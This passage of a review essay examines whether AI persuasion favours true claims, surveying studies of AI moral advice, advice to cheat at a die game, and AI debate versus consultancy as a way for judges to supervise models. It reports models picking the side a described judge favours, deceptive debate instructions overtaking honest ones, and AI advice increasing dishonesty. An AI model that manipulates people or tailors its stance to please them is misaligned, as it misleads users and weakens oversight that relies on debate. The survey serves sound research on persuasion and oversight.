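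But this time the rule-based system also reduced the utilitarian inclination by 0.60, while the outcome-based system left the deontological inclination almost unchanged. Subtracting one score from the other gives each person's balance between the two views, which the rule-based system shifted by 1.23 and the outcome-based system by 0.71. In the first study, the same calculation gives 0.99 and 0.89, so whether the two systems were equally persuasive depends on both the measure and the study.

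Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the AI hadn't discussed, such as legalising euthanasia, making vaccination compulsory, restricting gun ownership and allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each system changed support for the policies through the moral inclination it had strengthened. The stronger deontological inclination was associated with lower agreement with ten of the policies and a lower intention to vote for each of the 11. The largest reduction was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The stronger utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on support for any policy.

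These policies don't belong to one political camp, and people who lean towards rules wouldn't necessarily oppose all of them for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the pattern. They think deontological reasoning makes people wary of actively doing harm, and that supporting a new policy feels like an action while keeping the old one does not. If they are right, part of the rule-based system's effect was to make people more cautious about change. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants about repealing each policy instead of introducing it, because the effect on support for the policy should then reverse.

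The policy figures also need care because they are indirect effects. The researchers randomly assigned people to the systems, but not to levels of deontological inclination. People with strong deontological inclinations may dislike new policies for other reasons, such as a cautious temperament.

### Whether people adopted the principles

Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting shifts as a sign that participants had internalised the AI's arguments and weren't going along with it only for the moment. The scores from the conversations themselves can't establish this, because participants judged each dilemma right after discussing it. Anyone who took the AI's side 20 times would have appeared to acquire its principles.

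Someone who followed the outcome-based view perfectly would reject all the congruent harms and accept all the incongruent ones. Her U would then be 1, and D could not be calculated because the formula would divide by zero. The researchers excluded one such participant from the first study and four from the second.

The follow-up is better evidence because participants answered alone, but they were seeing the same 20 dilemmas for the third time. Someone who had decided two weeks earlier that an act was wrong could have repeated that answer from memory without adopting any general principle. The researchers chose the two-week gap partly to limit the effect of memory, but many people would remember a dilemma about killing someone for longer than that, especially after discussing it.

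The policy questions were new to participants, so they give some evidence that the influence spread beyond the dilemmas, but participants answered them straight after talking to the AI. One study therefore shows that the shift lasted on familiar questions, and the other suggests an immediate effect on unfamiliar ones. A much better test of internalisation would give people new dilemmas several weeks later. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors and military cadets, also suggests giving advice across many dilemmas over time to see whether people adopt an advisor's moral outlook.

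Even if the change was internalised, that wouldn't show it was an improvement, because people can internalise mistakes. But internalisation would matter a good deal for the effect on society, particularly if widely used systems tend to argue for the same view. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on the switch and bridge cases became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If people are about equally easy to move in either direction, this kind of drift could influence many users without being any better supported than the opposite drift.

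### Following reasons or following a recommendation

The true side of an argument can be more persuasive only if it has some advantage that listeners respond to, most obviously better reasons. But if listeners mostly respond to the fact that an AI recommended something, better reasons won't help much.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl followed up their trolley experiment with *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which compared ChatGPT's complete answers with versions that kept the recommendation but removed the argument. All 1,269 people in the analysis judged the bridge case, and the table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

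| Source named | Argument included | After advice to sacrifice one | After advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference in any row. Krügel and colleagues, who published the study as *Justification optional*, suggest that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people will accept almost any advice that relieves them of it. Participants who followed the advice also rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when identical words came from a moral advisor, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. They may have accepted the recommendation first and found reasons to approve of it afterwards.

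Few people will ever face a trolley case. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. The researchers distinguished deferring to an advisor, which means accepting a conclusion because the advisor endorses it, from being persuaded by the advisor's reasons.

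Their first study tested whether the source of advice mattered. They had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side of six dilemmas, then told some of the 189 British participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read the self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more self-interested, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the altruistic advice. The philosopher was no more persuasive than ChatGPT, even though participants rated him more reliable. Participants also thought the altruistic advice was much better, rating it 79 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 for the self-interested advice.

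The second study tested whether an AI's past performance affected its influence. The 490 participants asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before it advised them on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants thought poorly of the useless chatbot, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as the useful one's did.

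This study measured opinions before and after the advice, so it is a better test of symmetry. Landes and colleagues' statistical model implies that the self-interested advice moved people about 18 points toward the selfish end of the scale, while the altruistic advice moved them between 6 and 11 points toward the altruistic end. But the altruistic advice probably had less room to move people. In the third study, participants started 25 points on the altruistic side of the midpoint, leaving only 25 points to the altruistic end and 75 to the selfish end. If people in the second study started from a similar position, the altruistic advice moved them across a larger share of the available distance. As in the quiz experiments, the method of calculation can change which side seems more persuasive.

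In the third study, all 663 participants received a self-interested recommendation, but the reasons that came with it varied. One group got plausible reasons, another got only a neutral description of the dilemma, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for $200. The plausible reasons had no significantly greater effect than the neutral description. The absurd ones backfired, moving people about 7 points towards altruism.

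Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if they see nothing obviously wrong. On this account, the true side has an advantage only when no one can find reasons for the false side that pass a quick check. An advanced chatbot can nearly always find such reasons, so it should be almost equally persuasive on either side of most moral questions.

The evidence for this explanation has two weaknesses. The reported averages imply that people moved about 10 points with plausible reasons and 7 without, so reasons may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm. The supposedly neutral advice also recommended selling the laptop "for more money", which is the main reason to sell it and could have led participants who hadn't given the extra $100 much weight to reconsider it.

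Deference may also matter less in longer conversations. Landes and colleagues gave participants four sentences about the dilemma, whereas the woman with the chatbot spent fifteen minutes raising objections and hearing replies. Content seemed to matter in the longer policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

### Arguments against a person's own verdict

Experimenters can make the starting positions comparable by arguing against whatever each person already believes. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, did this with 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged both the switch and bridge cases on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite verdict, read the argument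 aloud, and judged the case again.

| Case | Thought the sacrifice appropriate at first | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed | All who reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 65% | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Bridge | 27% | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Most people approved of using the switch, so most of the arguments about that case opposed the sacrifice. In the bridge case, most people disapproved, so most of the arguments favoured it. The two sets reversed similar shares of judgments, with no statistically significant difference. This gives some indirect support for symmetry, but the researchers did not match the arguments for and against the sacrifice, and the two cases differ in other ways besides the side ChatGPT usually took.

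In a dissertation on moral advice from AI and humans, Wolff found a less even pattern. People were less likely to keep their first choice when advice opposed it, especially if that choice was a utilitarian judgment in a dilemma about sacrificing someone. If this result generalizes, arguments against sacrifice have an advantage over arguments for it. AI and human advice had similar effects.

Older adults in Tamura and colleagues' study seemed easier to persuade, but the evidence is mixed. The overall age difference in reversals fell just short of statistical significance. Older adults shifted their ratings further than younger adults in the switch case, but not in the bridge case. In the bridge case, those who reversed had scored lower on nine out of ten tests of cognitive ability. The researchers suggest that older people may have used ChatGPT's argument to save mental effort. But only 12%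 of the older group had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so unfamiliarity may also have contributed.

People who found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment of it, and low confidence predicted reversal in the switch case. General trust in AI did not predict reversal. These results fit the experiments on factual questions, in which people without a firm view were easy to persuade of either answer.

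A reversal could be as small as a change from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". The scale had no neutral point, so even someone who was almost undecided counted as taking a side. The study also had no control group that judged the cases twice without hearing an argument, and some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. Before participants answered again, an experimenter reminded them of their first answer and they read an argument aloud, which may have made some feel that they were expected to reconsider. The study had no preregistered plan, so its findings about which people changed their minds need confirmation.

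### Advice to be dishonest

The studies so far mostly asked what people thought about imaginary situations. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) gave people a chance to cheat for real money. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 50p for each point they reported, up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. They couldn't identify individual liars, but they could detect lying across a group, because honest reports should average about 3.5.

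Before the roll, participants read a short piece of advice encouraging them either to be honest or to lie. People wrote some of the texts, and an early language model called GPT-J generated others after training on human examples. The researchers screened the human and AI texts the same way, checking that each was coherent and gave clear advice. A control group got no advice. In total, 1,817 people took part.

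People lied more after reading advice to lie, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This was true of both human and AI advice, whether or not people were told which they were reading.

The result is a useful warning against assuming that the more persuasive side of a persuasion symmetry test must be correct. Unlike the trolley cases, this question has an answer that most people would accept. It is wrong to lie about a die roll to get money you haven't earned. Anyone who made that assumption would have to conclude from this experiment that lying was right.

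Other explanations are more plausible. Lying paid better, and Leib and colleagues note that advice to break a rule can help people break it without thinking worse of themselves. People already know they should be honest, and they gain nothing by following advice to be honest. Such advice also can't improve the behaviour of anyone who would have been honest anyway.

The experiment measured what people did, which can differ from what they believed. The advice could have weakened a participant's resolve, so that she lied about her roll while still thinking that lying was wrong. A persuasion symmetry test that measures behaviour may therefore favour the tempting side even if neither argument changes what people think is right.

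An earlier experiment with 1,572 participants, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used GPT-2 and a two-player version of the die task. It also found that dishonest AI advice has a corrupting effect, so the evidence for that effect doesn't rest on a single experiment. But the two experiments were so similar that they provide little evidence about whether the same imbalance would appear outside this kind of game.

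The second study by Landes and colleagues is a more independent comparison. Self-interested advice moved people further there too, though their starting positions may explain that. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found instead that when people chose between smaller and larger rewards, ChatGPT's advice had no effect if it recommended taking a small reward immediately. The Save the Children experiment also showed that an AI can get people to give up some of their own money, though it included no arguments against donating. Selfish advice may often have an advantage, but there isn't enough evidence to say it usually does.

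### What an even result leaves open

Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing that one underlying model can move moral judgments equally far in opposite directions. Such symmetry would not show that a moral question has no right answer, because the first two conspiracy experiments also gave nearly even results even though one side was right.

No one scored the moral judgments as right or wrong, so we can't tell from these studies whether either group's judgment improved. Both groups may have learned something. Deontology and utilitarianism are not exact opposites, and most people think both rules and outcomes matter. Someone who had given too little thought to outcomes could have benefited from the outcome-based system, and someone too willing to sacrifice others could have benefited from the rule-based one. The first study fits this possibility, since each system strengthened one inclination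 without significantly weakening the other.

Researchers could investigate part of this with the dilemmas they already have. Both views reject the harm in the ten congruent dilemmas, so people who rejected it more often after talking to an AI would have improved by either standard. The inclination scores alone don't show this, because a person's utilitarian score rises whether she rejects more of the harms that both views condemn or accepts more of the harms on which they disagree.

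## Experiments in which two AI systems argue before a judge

In most of the experiments so far, each person heard an argument for one side and no reply to it. If true claims have an advantage that shows up in a debate between two AI systems but not in one-sided persuasion, judges should be right more often after the debate than before it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy resembles the woman's conversation with her chatbot. It also contains a persuasion symmetry test, because the same system argues for true and false answers before similar judges.

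### Stories that the judge could not read

An early success came from debates between people. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to argue about old science-fiction stories and to judge one another's debates. Both debaters had the whole story, typically about 28,000 characters long, and each defended one of two answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine.

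Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilful persuaders would make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

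Later AI debaters did better. Khan and colleagues (2024) also used story questions, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Khan's team found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, saw a similar pattern with an AI judge. They improved the debaters' instructions over 20 generations, each time keeping the versions that won most often. In one run, the correlation between how persuasive a set of instructions was and how often the judge found the right answer was 0.89. That run used only ten questions, and it included instructions that the researchers had deliberately bred to be bad, which may have inflated the correlation. Because both debaters followed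 the same instructions when accuracy was measured, the result suggests that a judge learns more from two skilled persuaders than from two poor ones, but it doesn't show that the more persuasive side is usually right. By the end of another run, instructions that relied on deception had overtaken those that relied on rational argument.

The hidden story gives the honest side an advantage. Suppose the question is why a captain left his ship, and the story says that he was ill. The debater defending that answer can quote the sentence. Her opponent can't make up a quotation saying he deserted, so he has to look for an ambiguous passage. As with the signed inspection reports from the pig farm, the debaters can withhold quotations but can't fake them. The judge also knows nothing about the story at first, so most accurate information will help her.

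A debate about whether it is wrong to buy bacon has no hidden text that could settle it. Even on factual questions, debate has a weaker record when the debaters have no such text to quote. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate in these cases was not consistently more accurate than asking an AI judge the question directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

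### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when judges have firm opinions about the subject, as people often do about public controversies but not about an unfamiliar story. They screened 650 candidates and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and had relevant sources to cite. The judges could ask questions during the three rounds.

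| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate led by 10 points overall and by 15 among people with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics it led by about 5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

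Rahman and colleagues also report how often a consultant changed a judge's mind when the two disagreed. Judges who started out wrong switched to the consultant's right answer in 75% of 83 sessions, while judges who started out right switched to the consultant's wrong answer in 51% of 140 sessions. Judges were thus about one and a half times as likely to switch when the consultant was right.

The true side had a clearer advantage here than Jones and colleagues found when GPT-4.5 argued against answers that students felt unsure about. The consultants' scientific sources, the judges' questions and, as in the quiz experiments, some judges' prior knowledge may each have helped the true side.

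Yet consultancy left the judges slightly less accurate overall. They had started out right more often than wrong, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed judges' minds at a higher rate, but those arguing for the wrong answer had more chances to do so. As a result, consultants in these sessions talked judges out of 71 right answers and 62 wrong ones.

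Debate protected right answers much better than consultancy did. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. The difference was largest for those with little confidence. Among judges who had given a right answer but were at most 40% confident in it, 12% abandoned it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Someone like the woman, who has no firm view, may therefore have the most to gain from hearing an opponent.

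The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies, but the same 68 people judged them all, so it provides less evidence than it would if each had a different judge. The debaters also had sources that the judges had not read, which may have given the honest side some of the advantage that a hidden story gives it.

### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, describes debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one, a debater argued that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other argued that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each made three statements of up to 100 words.

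The study involved 507 people in five experiments, but its main comparison is between 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Each person judged only one exchange.

| Format | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57% → 73% |

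About 35% of the people who were wrong before reading a debate changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. In consultancy the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant was about as likely to mislead someone who was right as to correct someone who was wrong. The debate result therefore isn't explained by readers having more wrong answers to correct, although they did start out below the 50% that guessing would give. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, but it didn't improve average accuracy.

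The final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above guessing, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

They also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. After reading about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Of the 89 participants, 58.4% chose correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

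Combining verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers took majority votes from groups of three judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Discussing a debate together added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

### AI judges and their majorities

AI judges gained less than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a decline that was not quite statistically significant), and three other commercial models hardly changed. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debates had less room to improve their accuracy.

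The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judges, to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. These judges were right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. Judges instructed to hold the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, so debate moved both groups slightly further towards what they already believed. Some other models that started with false beliefs became more accurate after debate, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

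The researchers then had AI judges discuss the debates in panels of three or seven. Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's view, whether or not it was right.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
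| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often, even though they had been more confident. This is weak evidence that falsehood had an advantage. Once the researchers accounted for both sides' confidence, the difference in the three-judge panels could have been due to chance. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly. In the mixed panels, incorrect minorities gave way more often, but the researchers had also given those judges different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

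These panels illustrate the theoretical worry that a majority vote can't remove a mistake most of the judges share. Human judges have shared weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that cognitive biases can pull people's verdicts towards one side of an AI debate whether or not that side is right.

### Debates about moral questions

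The judge's own views matter even more when there is no right answer to check the verdict against. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a struggling student cheat in an exam he needs to pass. In another, the police ask a doctor to castrate a sex offender. Some dilemmas are much easier, such as the one about whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have.

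The researchers first measured what four models "believed": OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 questions, five times each, required it to take a stance, and treated its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

The four models debated one another on all of these. In the main format, both debaters wrote at the same time, with three turns each of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, then decided which stance was right. Each pair of models debated each question twice, switching sides, and the judge read the arguments in both orders, which produced 24 verdicts per question. The researchers had the models switch sides because they expected some stances to be easier to defend, which would have given one debater an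 unfair advantage.

The models swapped sides, so neither argued the better side more often than its opponent. This makes it possible to compare their rhetorical skill. o3 was the best debater, with win rates of 61% against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini.

In a second format, the debaters took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first and had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

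The main finding was that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. The researchers gave each model two chess-style ratings, which rose with wins and fell with losses, one for debates in which it defended its belief and one for debates in which it opposed it. The first was higher for every model, though the size of the gap varied with the model and the format. Consultants also won the judge over more often when they believed their side.

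### Which side a model prefers to argue

Before the turn-taking debates and the consultancies, Carro and colleagues asked models to choose a side to defend and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the models' own views. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might have to convince a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own views when they were given no description of the judge.

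This strategy was sensible because the AIs were instructed to win, but it weakens the evidence a listener gets from an AI's choice of side. If the woman's chatbot picks the side she seems to favour, she learns only its guess about her views.

### A judge with settled opinions

In most scenarios, the judge chose the same stance even after the models swapped sides, which showed how much the outcome depended on the question.

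| Format | Verdicts per scenario | Average share for the more common side | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column is above 50% because a few coin tosses rarely split evenly. Agreement among the judge's verdicts was well above this level in every format.

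In consultancy, each of the four models argued each side of a scenario once. If the judge had believed every consultant, its verdicts would have split evenly. Instead, an average of 77.7% favored the more successful side, which means that consultants for that side persuaded the judge about 55 percentage points more often than consultants for the other side, for example 95% of the time against 40%. Random verdicts would produce an apparent gap of about 27 points, because the more successful side is identified only after counting the verdicts. Even allowing for this, the persuasion symmetry test showed a large difference between the two sides across 145 moral and subjective questions.

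The unevenness could be a truth advantage. Almost everyone agrees that a trainer shouldn't lie about his qualifications, and a judge given good arguments for both sides should usually reach that verdict. But Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They told the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective, but did not ask for its own answers before the debates. If it already believed that the trainer should be honest, it may have reached the same verdict without the debate. Its verdicts were less consistent in consultancy, where it could be given an argument for the side it disagreed with and no opposing argument.

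### Did belief make the models more persuasive?

The same problem affects the finding about belief. Suppose all four models believe that the trainer should be honest, and the judge picks honesty 85% of the time whoever defends it. Models arguing for their own belief will then win 85% of the time and models arguing against it will win 15%, even if belief has no effect on how well they argue. Swapping the sides doesn't separate the effect of belief from the advantage of having the easier side, because all four models believe the easier side.

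The models probably agreed on many of the scenarios. Carro and colleagues grouped the questions by the moral rule the models put first, and found, for example, that all four consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. A better test would use questions on which the models disagree. If o3 thinks the teacher should report the student and Claude thinks he shouldn't, researchers could have both models argue both sides and see whether each did relatively better when arguing for the side it believed.

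Training may also explain some of the results. Companies train these models to be honest and to give answers that people approve of. A model could therefore be more practised at defending approved positions, or hold back when arguing against them, without any insight into which positions are correct. The judge probably had similar training, so it may have shared many of the debaters' opinions.

The debaters' instructions are another possible cause. In the turn-taking debates and the consultancies, the researchers told each model to convince a judge they had described, who was likely to oppose the model's belief. The real judge was neutral. A model arguing against its own belief may therefore have lost because it appealed to revenge to win over the vindictive judge in the description, and this put off the real one.

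Carro and colleagues take their result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They define lying as arguing for something the speaker believes is false, whether or not it is false. The result is consistent with this idea under that definition, but differences in how easy each side was to argue and the judge's own opinions could have produced it even if lying had no effect.

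### Better arguments that lost

The researchers also compared the quality of the arguments by asking GPT-5-chat to choose the better of two arguments that a model had made on the same question, one for its own belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat was not told which model had written them or what that model believed. For all four models, it tended to prefer the arguments against the writer's belief, rating them as clearer and more relevant. It also tended to rate them as better supported by evidence.

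The arguments that won more often did not score higher for quality. Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars, who have to work harder and often tell longer, more elaborate stories. They doubt how far this applies to AI systems, which don't work like human minds.

The judge's opinions offer a simpler explanation. A debater defending honesty before a judge who already favours it doesn't need to say much. The opponent has to find unusual evidence and attack the obvious view. This may produce a cleverer case that loses anyway, because the judge can admire an argument for lying about qualifications and still think that lying is wrong.

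The gap may also reflect a difference between two models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners and GPT-5-chat rated the arguments. Having each model do both jobs would test this. The tasks differed too, because Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole exchanges while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments taken from them.

If the gap is real, it limits what the woman can learn by inspecting an argument. In this experiment, the clear language, relevant points and plentiful evidence she might sensibly look for were slightly more typical of models arguing for something they didn't believe. Participants in the conspiracy experiments similarly rated the arguments for the false side as stronger.

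### An artificial audience and a trained belief

No human judged any of these moral debates. The results may not apply to people, because in later experiments on unfamiliar science, people and AI systems responded differently to the same kind of debate. A human audience might have been easier to persuade than Claude 3.5 Haiku, or might have started with more varied opinions. The four debaters were also only moderately more capable than the judge, and much stronger systems have since replaced them.

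Few other results are available for comparison. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the 2025 experiment as the one exception to the field's reliance on questions with a ground truth. The researchers used only factual questions in their 2026 study because a change in moral opinion would not show that a person's judgment had improved. They plan to study subjective questions separately, using other measures such as fairness.

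Even a reliable link between belief and persuasiveness would not show which moral beliefs are true. A model counted as believing something if it kept giving the same answer, and a model can be just as consistent when it is mistaken. If a company had trained a chatbot to regard factory farming as acceptable, a persuasion symmetry test could favour buying bacon solely because of that training.

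## What could favour a true moral claim, and how moral opinion moves

If training can make a chatbot better at defending a false moral view, an uneven result supports a claim only when something links moral truth to persuasiveness. On factual questions the link is often obvious, because the right answer has evidence that the wrong one lacks.

In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis reported that groups solving mathematics problems usually adopted the right answer if even one member had it, a pattern known as "truth wins". They set out four conditions that make this possible. The members share a system of rules, such as arithmetic, and they have enough information to reach the answer. Those who are wrong know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

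Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If one correct member can convince the others, the group will be right 83% of the time, compared with 16% if the majority decides. On matters of judgment, where nobody can demonstrate the answer, groups tend to follow the majority.

Few moral questions meet the first condition. Alice and Bob disagreed about whether Nadia's promise was worth £10 and had no agreed method for working it out. But listeners may be able to check parts of a moral argument even when they can't check its conclusion, and those checks could give the true side an advantage.

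### True factual premises

Some moral errors rest on factual ones. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away were suffering from a mental illness. A defender of slavery limited to true claims could not have used this one, while an abolitionist would still have had plenty to use. If false moral views depend on false facts more often than true ones do, accurate information will tend to help the true side, at least where the dispute is partly factual. But accurate information won't move someone who already knows that pigs suffer and thinks animal suffering counts for very little.

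A bigger difficulty is that facts can support the wrong side. Suppose executing murderers deters other murders but is still wrong. A persuader who has to be accurate can then cite deterrence in favour of execution, and an honest opponent can't deny the effect. Listeners would end up better informed about deterrence but possibly further from the moral truth.

### Consistency

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They could wade in and save the child, getting only their clothes muddy, and nearly everyone agrees that they should. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can prevent deaths abroad with a similarly small sacrifice ought to do that too. He takes readers' existing belief that they should save the child and applies it to a case they hadn't thought of as similar, so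 they don't have to accept a whole moral theory first.

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this kind of thinking consistency reasoning. Someone judges two cases differently, and a critic says there is no morally relevant difference between them. The person who made the judgments then has to find such a difference or change one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Campbell and Kumar's view is among the more optimistic responses to the conflict between fast, emotional moral reactions and slower, more deliberate ones, because they think consistency reasoning is well suited to handling that conflict.

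Consistency reasoning could give true moral claims an advantage if false moral views clash with people's other judgments more often than true ones do. But, as in the debate about Nadia's promise, a listener can't tell from the conflict alone which judgment to give up.

Suppose the chatbot asks the woman whether it would be acceptable to keep pregnant dogs in crates too narrow to turn round in. She says no, and can't think of a relevant difference between dogs and pigs. She might stop buying bacon, or she might decide that she has been sentimental about dogs. A chatbot defending factory farming could use the same comparison to persuade her of the second conclusion.

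In practice people tend to keep the judgment they are surer of. Hardly anyone responds to Singer by deciding to let the child drown, which gives his argument an advantage over the reverse argument. But people can be very sure of something false. Critics of American slavery pointed out that it contradicted the principle that all men are created equal. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, made his views more consistent but no better by rejecting the principle, which he attacked in an 1848 speech as a dangerous error.

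Widely shared judgments may not settle the matter either. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, considers the possibility that common morality is inconsistent. If it is, we must give up some ordinary judgments, and we can't tell which from their popularity.

A persuader can also influence which judgment people revise by choosing which case they see first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They presented related moral cases, including the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. People who had just considered pushing the stranger off the bridge tended to judge the switch case more harshly than people who saw the switch case first.

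The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It even affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. These were survey answers. A philosopher writing a book on the subject might notice the influence and correct for it, but the woman in a fifteen-minute chat probably wouldn't, and the chatbot decides which case she hears first.

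### Considerations that almost everyone accepts

A true moral claim might also have an advantage because its best arguments appeal to things that nearly everybody cares about. Researchers led by Pontus Strimling have studied a closely related idea they call argument advantage, which is the degree to which one side of a moral issue is better supported by the kinds of argument that most people accept.

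The theory builds on research in moral psychology that sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. In American surveys, both liberals and conservatives say that harm, fairness and liberty matter to their moral judgments, while loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. So the side of an issue that can appeal to harm, fairness and liberty has a larger audience.

To measure the advantage, the researchers ask people a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then choose from a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". They tick the ones that justify their own answer and, separately, the ones they would expect an opponent to use. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, give the formula for four widely accepted kinds of argument (harm,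 violence, fairness and liberty):

argument advantage of "yes" = (kinds ticked for "yes") / 4 − (kinds ticked for "no") / 4

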